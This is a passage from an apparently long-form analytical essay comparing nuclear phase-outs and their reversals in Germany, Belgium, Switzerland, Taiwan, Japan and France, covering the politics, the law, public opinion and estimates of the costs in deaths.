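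As with the projections for Chernobyl, nobody can identify the people who died. That objection is weaker here, because there is much better evidence for the harm from ordinary air pollution than for the harm from very low doses of radiation. The energy researcher Mark Delucchi raised another reservation in Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*. He said the more important question is how much nuclear power the world should have once it has stopped using fossil fuels. That is a different question from whether Germany should have closed reactors while it was still burning coal.

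The exit lowered the risk of an accident and left less waste to store. Jarvis and his colleagues think policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to conclude that these benefits outweighed the harm. A rough calculation supports them. German regulators assumed that a meltdown with a leak from the containment building would happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, although after Chernobyl they accepted that it was more likely than they had thought. Suppose the true risk was a hundred times higher, or one in 10,000 per reactor each year. Closing ten reactors would then prevent one such accident every thousand years on average. To justify even €3 billion a year in costs, that accident would have to cost €3 trillion.

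Even so, 81 percent of Germans supported the exit in a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites. He suggests that people remembered being afraid after Chernobyl, while hardly anyone could connect a death from lung or heart disease with a particular coal plant. Jarvis told Grist that air pollution had been "a second order consideration at best" in the German debate, which had concentrated on electricity prices and carbon emissions. Coal replaced nuclear power, as it had in the Tennessee Valley, and Germany would have avoided much of the harm by closing its coal plants first.

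### The last winter

Germany had only three reactors left when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and they were due to close at the end of the year. The country was then buying 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia, and it lost most of that supply over the following months. The Free Democrats, by then in a coalition with the Social Democrats and Greens, wanted to keep the reactors open longer. The Greens would accept at most keeping two of them in reserve for a short time. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, overruled both parties and allowed all three reactors to run until 15 April 2023.

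Schneider attributes the refusal to go further to the Greens' opposition to nuclear power, which had been part of the party's identity since it was founded. That was surely the main reason, but there were practical ones too. The owners had planned for closure for more than a decade and had ordered no new fuel, which takes a year or more to obtain. The three plants produced only about 6 percent of Germany's electricity, and much of the missing gas had been used for heating and industry, where a reactor is little help.

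By then public opinion had changed. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD in the week of the closure, 59 percent of Germans said it was wrong and 34 percent said it was right. The reactors still closed because the law passed in 2011, when fear was strong, remained in force after opinion changed. Keeping the plants open would have required a majority in parliament, and the governing parties could not agree on this.

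### Why Germany has not reopened them

Legally, the exit is easy to undo. Parliament banned reactors by ordinary law and could lift the ban by a simple majority, which is not possible in Austria. The Christian Democrats, who passed the 2011 law, have governed again since May 2025 under Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a critic of the exit. But they govern with the Social Democrats, and the coalition agreement does not include a return to nuclear fission. Schneider reports that the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, has turned to energy security and stable prices and plans more gas-fired power stations. In early 2026 Merz called the exit a serious strategic mistake, and a few weeks later he said it could not be reversed.

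The Christian Democrats could find more votes for nuclear power in the far-right Alternative for Germany, which wants reactors back, but they refuse to govern with it. They therefore depend on the Social Democrats or the Greens, the two parties that wrote the first phase-out law. Sweden's conservatives, by contrast, accepted support from a nationalist party that also wanted reactors.

Even a new majority would have trouble finding someone to run the plants. The owners have said repeatedly that they do not want to restart them. They have lost the right to generate electricity there, many of the trained staff have moved on or retired, and dismantling has begun at all three reactors that closed last. Demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Grafenrheinfeld in 2024 and at Gundremmingen in October 2025. Economists use the term lock-in when laws, contracts, dismantled plants or lost skills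 make a decision costly to reverse. The lock-in grows with every component that workers remove, and a utility that had to replace them would pay closer to the price of a new reactor than to that of the American restarts.

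## Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan: phase-out laws later repealed or reopened

Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan also passed laws to phase out nuclear power, but unlike Germany they have started to undo them. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. The Swiss parliament voted in June 2026 to lift a ban on new reactors, but voters still have to decide. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025, and ten months later the state electricity company submitted a plan to restart the plant.

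### Belgium: a timetable that parliament kept changing

The Belgian government imposed a moratorium on new plants in 1988, two years after Chernobyl, but the country's seven reactors kept running and produced more than half of its electricity. In January 2003 parliament passed a phase-out law that banned new reactors and limited each existing one to 40 years of operation. The law owed more to the green parties, which were by then in the governing coalition, than to the accident. The first reactor would close in 2015 and the last in 2025, so the politicians who voted for the law would not have to replace any electricity for twelve years.

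The law also let ministers take emergency measures by royal decree if they saw a threat to the electricity supply. They could override the closure dates only in a case of "force majeure", which normally means an event outside anyone's control. While the law was still a draft, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International noted that nobody had defined the term in this context. It also reported estimates that gas might have to meet 85 percent of demand once the reactors closed, which would leave the country exposed to gas prices. A decade later, Kunsch and Friesewinkel (2014), in *Nuclear energy policy in Belgium after Fukushima*, found that Belgium still had no well-defined plans for replacing the reactors.

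Parliament could also amend the law, and in 2013 it did so to give some reactors more time. Doel 1 shut on schedule in February 2015, but in June parliament passed a law that allowed it to restart and run for another ten years, and gave its twin, Doel 2, nearly ten more. Electrabel, the Belgian subsidiary of the French energy company Engie, agreed with the state on about €700 million of modernisation work at the two reactors. Fukushima had led Germany to bring closures forward, but Belgium postponed some of its own twice within five years of the accident.

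Two environmental groups challenged the 2015 extension because parliament had passed it without first assessing its effect on the environment. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that the law required an assessment, but said in *The Belgian law extending the operating life of nuclear power stations* (2019) that a national court could temporarily leave such an extension in force if there was a "genuine and serious threat" to the electricity supply. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the extension in March 2020 but kept its effects until the end of 2022 at the latest, as the court's president, Luc Lavrysen, explains in *Case C-411/17, Inter-Environnement Wallonie and Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen*. Concern about supply therefore kept the two reactors running after the annulment. The legal scholar Ilina Cenevska argues that governments should have this latitude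 only in highly exceptional circumstances, because they could easily abuse it.

### What the gas crisis saved

All seven Belgian reactors were still in service when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In March the government agreed to negotiate with Engie to keep the two youngest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running for ten years beyond their 2025 closing date. Tinne Van der Straeten, the energy minister who led the talks, belonged to Groen, the Flemish green party that had helped bring about the 2003 phase-out law. Her role is good evidence that the crisis changed the policy.

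The other five reactors closed despite the crisis. Doel 3 closed in September 2022 and Tihange 2 in January 2023, while Europe was still short of gas. Doel 1 followed in February 2025, Tihange 1 in September and Doel 2 in December (World Nuclear News, *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended*, 2026). Keeping the two youngest open was also expensive for the state, which became half-owner of both. It took over Engie's responsibility for nuclear waste in return for €15 billion, so taxpayers will probably have to pay the difference if the waste costs more than that.

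The French-speaking liberals and Flemish nationalists had wanted to repeal the phase-out law for years, but The Brussels Times' *'A new energy era'* explains that this was out of the question while the greens were in government. A coalition without the greens took office in early 2025, and in May parliament voted for repeal by 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions. Belga News Agency's *Belgium abandons nuclear exit plans* reports that the greens voted against and the French-speaking Socialists abstained.

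The repeal removed the closing dates and the ban on new reactors, but it did not extend any reactor's life, so Tihange 1 and Doel 2 still closed later that year. The government is now trying to restart some of the closed reactors. In April 2026 it opened talks with Engie about buying all seven, and Engie paused dismantling work during the talks. According to The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors*, workers had been due within weeks to remove important control equipment from Tihange 1, one of the reactors most likely to restart.

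*Questions grow in Belgium over plan to nationalize Engie nuclear plants* (Dayanc, 2026) cites a Le Monde estimate that restarting the closed reactors would cost €3 billion to €4 billion, partly to meet safety standards introduced after Fukushima. That is a small fraction of the roughly €40 billion mentioned for Sweden's three new reactors. But the government and Engie disagree about what the business is worth. In October Prime Minister Bart De Wever had draft laws ready to force a sale, and in November the two sides gave themselves until 12 December to agree.

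Belgium's green parties are also reconsidering their opposition to nuclear power. In November 2026, Groen's leaders asked members to accept that it could have a role if it was safe, affordable and quick to build, according to ABC Color's *Partidos ecologistas belgas se plantean revisar su histórico rechazo a la energía* (2026). The co-president of Ecolo, the French-speaking green party, said that the answer was no for now.

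### Switzerland: a ban without closing dates

In May 2011, two months after the Fukushima accident, the Swiss cabinet decided not to replace the country's five reactors when they closed. In 2017, voters approved an energy law that banned new nuclear plants from 2018. The law set no closing dates for existing reactors, which may run for as long as they are safe. Voters had already rejected a Green proposal to close reactors after 45 years in November 2016.

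Mühleberg's owner chose to close it in 2019, and the other four Swiss reactors still run. Beznau 1, which started up in 1969, is the oldest working reactor in Europe and is due to close in 2033, a year after its neighbour Beznau 2. The Swiss gave up reactors that might have been built decades later but kept the electricity they already had, which was much easier to ask of voters than the Belgian timetable.

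The Swiss government has wanted to lift the ban since 2024. It opposed "Stop the Blackout", a popular initiative on the security of the electricity supply, but used the occasion to offer a counter-proposal that would allow new reactors. Parliament approved the counter-proposal on 18 June 2026. Infobae's *El Parlamento suizo aprueba el plan para permitir nuevas centrales nucleares* (2026) reports that the government called new plants an "insurance policy" in case renewable energy fell short, and cited its target of net zero emissions by 2050, Switzerland's need for imported electricity in winter, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

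Opponents needed 50,000 signatures within 100 days to force a popular vote on the change. By October an alliance of left-wing and centrist parties had submitted more than 131,800, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). The ban stays in force until the vote.

Even if Switzerland lifts its ban on new reactors, it could be a long time before anyone builds one. Nobody has a concrete plan to do so, and parliament added a condition that funding for any new plant must be guaranteed in advance. The ban may therefore be preventing little at the moment, like the American state laws passed after utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

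### Taiwan: an anti-nuclear party in power

The authoritarian Kuomintang (KMT) government built Taiwan's six working reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, when the island was under martial law. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) grew out of the democracy movement and was founded in 1986, a year before martial law ended. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026), the DPP has opposed nuclear power since its founding, in alliance with environmental and civic groups. Opposition to reactors was therefore linked to opposition to the KMT. Unlike the German Greens, who needed a larger partner, the DPP could also win a national election on its own.

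Fukushima strengthened this opposition. Taiwan is an island with frequent earthquakes, so its people had better reason than Germans to fear a similar accident at home. The KMT was back in office by then, and in 2014 it gave in to protests and sealed the Lungmen plant, which was still under construction. Governments in Austria and New York had also abandoned plants that had never supplied a customer. Lungmen is the clearest example of the effect of fear in the three countries, because a party that favoured nuclear power gave up a plant on which the state had already spent heavily.

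The DPP won the presidency in January 2016, promising a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025, the year the last 40-year operating licence would expire, and soon put that deadline into law. Voters abolished the deadline in a referendum in November 2018, but the government kept refusing to extend licences. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) quotes the economics minister saying two months after the referendum that there would be no extensions or restarts, partly because of "strong public objection". That reason was strange so soon after the vote, though voters who disliked a legal deadline may still have disliked the plants.

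Taiwan's nuclear closures continued through the gas crisis of 2022. One plant had stopped by 2019, the second stopped in 2023, and the two reactors of the third, Maanshan, stopped in July 2024 and May 2025. Most of the replacement power came from fossil fuels. The government had planned to generate 50 percent of electricity from gas, 30 percent from coal and 20 percent from renewables. In 2025 gas supplied 47.8 percent, coal 35.4 percent and renewables 13.1 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026).

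### Taiwan's two votes and the restart plan

By 2025 the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party controlled the legislature. Days before the last reactor stopped, they raised the maximum operating life from 40 to 60 years. In August 2025 they put a restart of Maanshan to a referendum. About 4.3 million people voted for it and 1.5 million against, but the proposal failed because it also needed Yes votes from a quarter of the electorate, or about 5 million people.

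A second referendum, on 28 November 2026, asked whether to use nuclear power to revitalise the economy and abandon the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. According to preliminary results, about 7.4 million people voted Yes and 4.6 million voted No. Each side gained roughly three million votes compared with 2025, and the Yes share fell from about 74 percent to 62 percent. The proposal seems to have passed because more people voted, not because opponents had changed their minds. In 2025 opponents could help defeat the proposal by staying at home. Local elections were also set for the day of the second referendum, which would have raised turnout.

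The DPP government had changed its policy before the second vote. In November 2025 it said Taipower, the state electricity company, would prepare plans to reopen two of the three plants. Focus Taiwan attributes the reversal to air pollution, growing power demand from AI, and fear that China might blockade the island. In one American war game, Taiwan's gas reserves ran out after ten days of blockade.

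War in the Middle East then made the problem more urgent. Taiwan had bought a third of its gas from Qatar in 2025, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán busca recuperar la energía nuclear ante auge de la IA* (2026). By the end of August 2026, Taipower's gas costs were more than NT$70 billion (about $2.15 billion) above their prewar level, according to Liu (2026), *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*. The war can explain why business groups pressed for a faster restart, but the government had announced its change of policy months earlier.

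No Taiwanese reactor has permission to restart yet. In September 2026 the regulator approved an initial plan for Maanshan, which requires Taipower to inspect the plant's equipment and earthquake resistance before further reviews. The economics minister has named 2028 as the earliest restart date. UA.News' *Taiwan regulator approves Maanshan nuclear plant restart plan*, relaying the Taipei Times, reports that environmental groups also want a formal environmental assessment, which the environment ministry considers unnecessary. Belgian groups won a similar argument in court over Doel. The November referendum does not repeal the remaining phase-out provisions, and the cabinet responded to it by promising to speed up renewable energy.

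### Distant deadlines and energy shocks

Belgium and Taiwan set final deadlines for closing their reactors, which later governments would have to meet. Belgium's deadline was 22 years away and Taiwan's was nine, while Switzerland set none. The delay made a phase-out easier to accept, but it also gave later majorities time to change their minds, as happened in Sweden.

An exception to a phase-out law for security of supply mattered less than we might expect. Belgium's law had one, but parliament could extend the reactors' operating lives without it. Switzerland hardly needed one, because its law did not force any working reactor to close. In Taiwan, opposition legislators legalized longer operating lives, but the government wanted the reactors closed and did not have to use the option.

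The effect of an energy shock also depended on when it came and who was in office. Belgium still had all seven of its reactors running when the shock came, but it kept only two of them open. Taiwan's government kept closing reactors after 2022 and changed its position only once all of them had shut, possibly because Taiwan buys its gas by ship from fourteen countries and, unlike much of Europe, had never depended on Russian pipelines. Switzerland had no closure to cancel, so the shock there led to a debate about possible future reactors.

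Delay has made reversal harder in Taiwan and Belgium, the two countries that closed working plants. Taipower has ruled out restarting its oldest plant because the equipment has aged too badly, and Belgium would have to spend billions on reactors that were running a few years ago. Doel 1 is the only reactor in the three countries to have closed under a phase-out law and then run again. It restarted within a year, before Electrabel had begun dismantling it.

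## Japan: a national shutdown followed by slow restarts

On the day of the Fukushima accident, 37 of Japan's 54 reactors were operating (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*). Fourteen months later none were, although Japan never passed a law to give up nuclear power. Germany passed such a law in 2011 but kept its newest reactors running for almost twelve more years. By November 2026, Japanese utilities had restarted 15 reactors.

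### How the reactors stopped

Japanese reactors have to stop for a regular inspection about every 13 months. Some shut down when the earthquake struck, and the others went offline over the following months as their inspections came due, according to *Japan* (2026) by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international lobby. The government could therefore stop the whole fleet just by keeping reactors from restarting. In July 2011 it announced that to restart, reactors would first have to pass "stress tests", which simulate how a plant would cope with a worse earthquake or tsunami than its designers had assumed.

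The government intervened directly only once, in May 2011, when Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to stop its Hamaoka plant. Seismologists expect a great earthquake on that coast. Kan had no legal power to order the shutdown, but the company complied within days. Japan therefore did not have to defend a shutdown order in court, as Germany did, or compensate an owner for one.

Some of Japan's idle reactors had already stopped before the accident. *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), from the country's nuclear industry association, JAIF, lists three of the seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the Sea of Japan, as out of service since an earthquake in July 2007. The accident may well be why those three never restarted.

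The last working reactor, Tomari 3, stopped on 5 May 2012. Two reactors at Ohi restarted that July, despite large protests outside the prime minister's residence, and ran until their next inspections in September 2013. Japan then had no nuclear electricity for almost two years.

### The regulator, the governors and the courts

Before the accident, Japan's nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced that regulator in September 2012, and its standards took effect in July 2013. They required owners to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, for example, now has a seawall rising 15 metres above sea level, equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions and several backup power sources, according to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026). Within five years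 of the approval of their main construction plans, owners also had to build a separate facility that could keep a reactor under control after a terrorist attack.

By August 2026, owners had applied to restart 25 of the 33 remaining reactors. The NRA had approved 18 of these and rejected one, Tsuruga 2. Another 21 reactors had closed for good since the accident. Ten of these were at the two Fukushima plants, and nine of the other eleven had an output of less than 600 megawatts. The upgrades required after the accident were probably not worth the money for small, old reactors.

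The NRA has been willing to shut reactors down after approving their restart. In 2019 it decided to shut any restarted reactor whose owner missed the deadline for installing antiterrorism facilities. Mihama 3 restarted in June 2021 and had to stop that October because its owner missed the deadline. But in August 2026 the NRA extended the deadlines, which prevented at least one shutdown (Ziegler 2026, *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*).

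The utility also needs the consent of the local authorities, above all the prefecture's governor. JAIF lists this consent as a requirement but adds that it "is not legally binding". The requirement rests on custom and on safety agreements between utilities and local governments. A governor's power does not come from a national rule that the government could rewrite, as Suffolk County's did at Shoreham. In practice the custom has been strong, perhaps because a utility needs the prefecture's cooperation for as long as the plant runs.

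Residents have also gone to court, with more success than their German counterparts had in the 1970s. In March 2016 a court in Otsu halted Takahama 3 and 4, weeks after the NRA let them restart. A higher court overturned the injunction a year later. In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court stopped Ikata 3 because of the risk from a volcano about 130 kilometres away, and the order lasted until September 2018. Such rulings delayed enough restarts in 2017 to increase Japan's imports of coal and gas, according to the EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency.

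Higher courts have usually reversed these injunctions, so each has stopped reactors from operating for about a year. Evacuation may be a harder problem. In 2021 a court in Mito barred Tokai 2 from operating because local authorities had no adequate plans to evacuate the roughly 940,000 people living within 30 kilometres. The NRA had approved the reactor in 2018, and its owner was still working on safety measures in August 2026.

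### The count from 2010 to 2026

The reactor counts below come mainly from restart dates in *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), a chronology on Nippon.com. From 2015 onwards, each count is the number of reactors that had restarted by the end of that year, including any that were stopped for inspection or by a court. The 2026 count runs to November.

| Year | Reactors | What changed |
|---|---|---|
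| 2010 | 54 | Whole fleet, including idle reactors |
| 2011 | 37 | Running on 11 March, before the shutdown |
| 2012 | 2 | None from May, then Ohi 3 and 4 from July |
| 2013 | 0 | Ohi 3 and 4 stopped in September |
| 2014 | 0 | |
| 2015 | 2 | Sendai 1 and 2 |
| 2016 | 5 | Takahama 3 and 4, Ikata 3 |
| 2017 | 5 | |
| 2018 | 9 | Ohi 3 and 4, Genkai 3 and 4 |
| 2019 | 9 | |
| 2020 | 9 | |
| 2021 | 10 | Mihama 3 |
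| 2022 | 10 | |
| 2023 | 12 | Takahama 1 and 2 |
| 2024 | 14 | Onagawa 2, Shimane 2 |
| 2025 | 14 | |
| 2026 | 15 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 |

Far fewer reactors may be running on a given day than have restarted. In January 2021, only three of the nine restarted reactors were running, according to Reuters' *Current status of Japan's nuclear reactors* (2021). The dates in JAIF's list suggest that all 14 restarted reactors were generating electricity at the end of 2025.

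Nearly all the early restarts were in western Japan, at plants with pressurised-water reactors. Fukushima Daiichi had boiling-water reactors, and Modern Power Systems reports that the NRA gave priority to pressurised-water reactors because of public concern. No boiling-water reactor restarted until late 2024, more than thirteen years after the accident.

### From a zero goal to "maximum use"

Japan came closest to a phase-out in September 2012, when the government of Yoshihiko Noda, of the centre-left Democratic Party of Japan, proposed to end nuclear power during the 2030s. Business groups objected, and within days the cabinet declined to adopt the plan, promising only to take it into account. On 1 October the company building a reactor at Ohma, in the far north, resumed construction, though a reactor with a 40-year life would have run well past 2050. The goal was therefore in doubt even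 before Noda lost the election that December. Ohma was still unfinished in 2026.

The winner, Shinzo Abe of the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), dropped the zero goal. In its April 2014 energy plan, his government called nuclear power an important source of constant supply but promised to depend on it as little as possible. The official target for nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 became 20 to 22 percent, which the EIA said would require 25 to 30 working reactors.

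The LDP also loosened the limit on reactors' lives. In June 2012 parliament had set it at 40 years in principle, with a possible extension to 60. A law of May 2023 allowed owners to exclude from that limit years in which a reactor was idle for reasons such as the new standards, so one that lost ten years could run until it was 70. The accompanying ageing rules took effect in June 2025. JAIF reports that by early 2026, six of the restarted reactors were more than 40 years old.

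In February 2025 a new energy plan dropped the promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power and called for the "maximum use" of existing plants. The government expected AI data centres to increase demand for electricity. It wanted nuclear power's share of electricity to rise from less than 10 percent to about 20 percent by fiscal 2040, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025). Earlier governments had planned to reach roughly that share by 2030. In July 2026 the government added a policy of replacing two to five reactors by the 2040s.

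These plans have had a limited effect on restarts. During the gas crisis of 2022, the prime minister promised to speed up the restart of nine reactors by winter and seven more by the following summer, but Japan missed both targets, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. Kan's government had been able to stop the fleet mostly by waiting, but restarts depended on the NRA approving reactors, governors consenting and judges lifting injunctions, none of which the prime minister could order.

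### Why opposition did not become a phase-out

For most of the decade after the accident, newspaper polls found more Japanese against restarting reactors than in favour. In February 2023, a poll by the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper found a narrow majority for restarts for the first time. Similar opposition had helped produce laws phasing out nuclear power in Germany and Taiwan.

Japan had no party comparable to the German Greens to represent anti-nuclear opinion. The Democratic Party had supported nuclear power before the accident and drew support from unions in the electricity industry. By the December 2012 election it was unpopular for other reasons, and several smaller parties competed for the anti-nuclear vote. The LDP won 294 of the 480 seats in the lower house with about 28 percent of the party-list vote. The Tomorrow Party, which had campaigned hardest against nuclear power, won nine.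 The LDP had built Japan's nuclear industry and, unlike the German Social Democrats, did not need an anti-nuclear partner to govern.

Import costs gave the LDP another reason to refuse a phase-out. Fossil fuels' share of electricity generation rose from 62 to 88 percent in the four years after the earthquake. The economy ministry estimated that replacing nuclear power cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65 percent of Japan's economic output. The EIA gave a similar estimate of about $30 billion a year for additional fuel imports. Because finished reactors are cheap to run, almost all the nuclear electricity lost between 2011 and 2015 can be attributed to the accident rather than to the cost of nuclear power.

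The later years are less clear. Before the accident, Japan planned to get half of its electricity from nuclear power by 2030, according to the World Nuclear Association, but nobody knows how many of the reactors needed for this utilities would have built. Mismanagement has also kept some existing reactors shut. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka nuclear plant, and in September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there. Its president and chairman resigned. An independent regulator would have had reason to stop that restart whatever the public thought of nuclear power.

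LDP governments could withstand the opposition because they did not force restarts on unwilling prefectures. Most voters never had to choose between closing the reactors by law and rapidly restarting the whole fleet. Because no law required a phase-out, owners could maintain idle plants and wait.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity, belongs to TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. The NRA approved the plant's sixth reactor in December 2017. It later banned TEPCO from operating the reactor after finding flaws in the plant's protection against terrorists, as Adnkronos' *(Update) Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs* reports. After the ban ended, TEPCO still waited for the consent of Niigata's governor, Hideyo Hanazumi.

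To win that consent, the national government extended financial support to local authorities within 30 kilometres of nuclear plants, up from 10, and agreed to pay for all the evacuation routes from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. TEPCO promised 100 billion yen to encourage new businesses and jobs. Hanazumi agreed on 21 November 2025, but said he was risking his political career and would let others decide whether he should stay in office, according to Yeni Şafak's *Dünyanın en büyük nükleer santralinde faaliyet başlamıştı*. The prefectural assembly backed him in December.

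TEPCO started the reactor on 21 January 2026 and began shutting it down the next day, after an alarm sounded while operators were withdrawing control rods. An NRA official said the fault did not appear to affect safety, according to The Japan News' *TEPCO Shuts Down Restarted Reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant* (2026). After another delay, commercial operation began on 16 April. TEPCO plans to run the reactor until an inspection in April 2027.

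The plant's other six reactors remain shut. In January TEPCO hoped to restart Unit 7 by 2030 and was considering closing Units 1 and 2 permanently, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6* (2026). In late November TEPCO said that a worker shortage and other factors would delay Unit 7's antiterrorism facility by more than a year beyond August 2029. Unit 6 must also shut down if its own facility is not ready by April 2031, according to *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at Niigata N-Plant*.

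### Electricity prices and deaths in cold weather

Neidell and colleagues asked whether the shutdown killed people by making electricity more expensive. Until 2016, a single company in each of Japan's ten electricity regions sold power to households at prices the government regulated. Before the accident, reactors had supplied 44 percent of the electricity in Hokkaido and Kansai but none in Okinawa. Regional prices had moved together until then, but between January 2011 and December 2014 they rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region and 14 percent in Okinawa. Households had not caused these differences, so the economists could use them much like an experiment.

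They collected monthly data for 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. They found that a 10 percent price rise led households to use about 3 percent less electricity two months later, after the higher bills had arrived. A day below freezing raised the monthly death rate by about 0.67 percent compared with a day at 15 to 19°C, and a 10 percent higher electricity price increased that effect by about a third.

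Two findings support this explanation. Higher prices had no clear effect on deaths in mild or hot weather, and the extra deaths in the cold came from heart and circulatory disease, which low temperatures are known to aggravate. The economists calculated that higher prices caused 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. Those cities had 28 percent of Japan's population, so if the rest of the country responded the same way, the national total would be more than 4,500.

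They compare this with the 130 deaths that another study projected from the accident's radiation, and with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The total of 1,362 is slightly more than the estimate for the 21 cities, so the claim that higher prices killed more people than the accident and evacuation combined depends on the national figure. That figure is less certain, because freezing weather is most common in the north, where more homes heat with kerosene or gas. The main result holds when the economists leave out the northern cities, but that does not show how many people died there.

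The estimate also appears to attribute the whole price rise to the shutdown. Okinawa had no reactors, but its prices still rose by 14 percent, partly because oil was expensive. If Tokyo's prices would have risen as much without the shutdown, more than a third of the increase there had other causes. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out illness from the additional fossil-fuel pollution and any deaths after 2014, when prices remained at least 10 percent above their pre-accident level.

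*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, suggested in its abstract that the decision to stop the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The published abstract drops that comparison, although the text keeps a version of it. Even if the numbers are right, they do not show that the shutdown was a mistake. Stopping the other reactors could only prevent deaths from another accident, not from the one at Fukushima. The study does not estimate how likely another accident was at plants that had not yet met the new standards, or how many people it would have killed.

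The study does show that keeping the reactors off led to deaths, some of which the government could have prevented without restarting any reactors. Cheaper electricity for poorer and older households in winter would have protected many of the people most at risk while the NRA carried out its reviews.

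## France, the Soviet Union and China: building on after an accident

In Japan, regulators, governors and judges could each keep a reactor shut against the prime minister's wishes. French governments faced almost no such obstacles in the 1970s, and France kept building reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. China stopped approving new reactors for nineteen months after Fukushima, then resumed. The Soviet Union, where the worst accident happened, also kept building at first, but from 1988 local protesters stopped one project after another.

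### France: a fleet ordered without a vote

In March 1974, a few months into the oil crisis, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that France would build nuclear reactors much faster. The country then imported about three-quarters of its energy. There had been no public or parliamentary debate about the plan, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by a group that researches the future of AI. The National Assembly first discussed the programme, briefly, in May 1975. By then the state electricity company, EDF, was launching the first 18 reactors, all of which were running by 1985. The government did not need parliament's approval because a 1963 decree, which ministers could issue on their own, set the basic rules for nuclear energy.

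France also had very few companies to coordinate. EDF produced the country's electricity and sold it to customers, and Framatome had a monopoly on building the reactors. In 1975 EDF settled on a single type, the pressurised-water reactor, which Framatome built at first under an American licence. EDF then cancelled two boiling-water reactors at Saint-Laurent, the only French cancellations counted in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001). In the United States, by comparison, 55 utilities built the 112 reactors running in 1994.

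Delmas and Heiman argue that the French programme survived because the state could keep its promises to the industry. A utility building a reactor has to trust the government not to change the rules. In the United States, they argue, divided government and independent courts stopped making such promises more believable once organised opponents appeared, because they could use the same courts, committees and state commissions to hold up a plant. Economists usually expect these institutions to help, because a new majority cannot easily break the promises. Delmas and Heiman cite a Nuclear Energy Agency estimate that interest during construction came to about $296 per kilowatt in the United States and $171 in France. Part of that gap had nothing to do with protest, since some American utilities with too much capacity were building slowly on purpose.

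### Protest with nowhere to go

Many French people opposed the programme. Support for nuclear power fell from 74 percent in 1974 to 47 percent in 1978. The largest and most violent demonstration took place in 1977 at Creys-Malville, where EDF and its partners were building the Superphénix fast breeder reactor. One protester died and about a hundred people were injured.

Opponents of nuclear plants had no lasting success through public inquiries or the courts. The government had to hold an inquiry before licensing a plant, but it included no hearing where critics could ask questions. Instead, an official appointed by the central government collected written comments and made a recommendation. Delmas and Heiman report that the government never refused a licence. EDF could also consider several sites at once and choose the one with the least resistance. Administrative courts suspended construction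 permits at Flamanville and Belleville-sur-Loire, but the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, lifted both suspensions within six months.

Polls taken after Three Mile Island suggest that many French people were resigned to the nuclear programme. More than 75 percent of respondents thought that a similar accident could happen in France and that the public would not be told the truth about it. Yet 45 percent wanted the programme to continue and 37 percent did not, a slightly more favourable result than before the accident. *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, an article in *Resources* by the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, says this was because few people expected to influence a policy made by the central administration.

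Elections were the only remaining way for protesters to change the programme. The Socialists supported them while in opposition, and when François Mitterrand became president in 1981, he abandoned a planned plant at Plogoff, in Brittany, where residents had fought the public inquiry with barricades. Otherwise his government continued the programme almost unchanged. It allowed local referendums on new plants, but regional bodies could overrule the results. The presidency was therefore a veto point, but Mitterrand mostly did not use it, although he had promised to.

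### Open and closed states

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt developed a general theory from a comparison of the anti-nuclear movements of France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. He classified the countries by how easily outsiders can get their demands into policy-making (open or closed) and how effectively the government can carry out its decisions (strong or weak). He classed Sweden as open and strong, the United States as open and weak, West Germany as closed and weak, and France as closed and strong.

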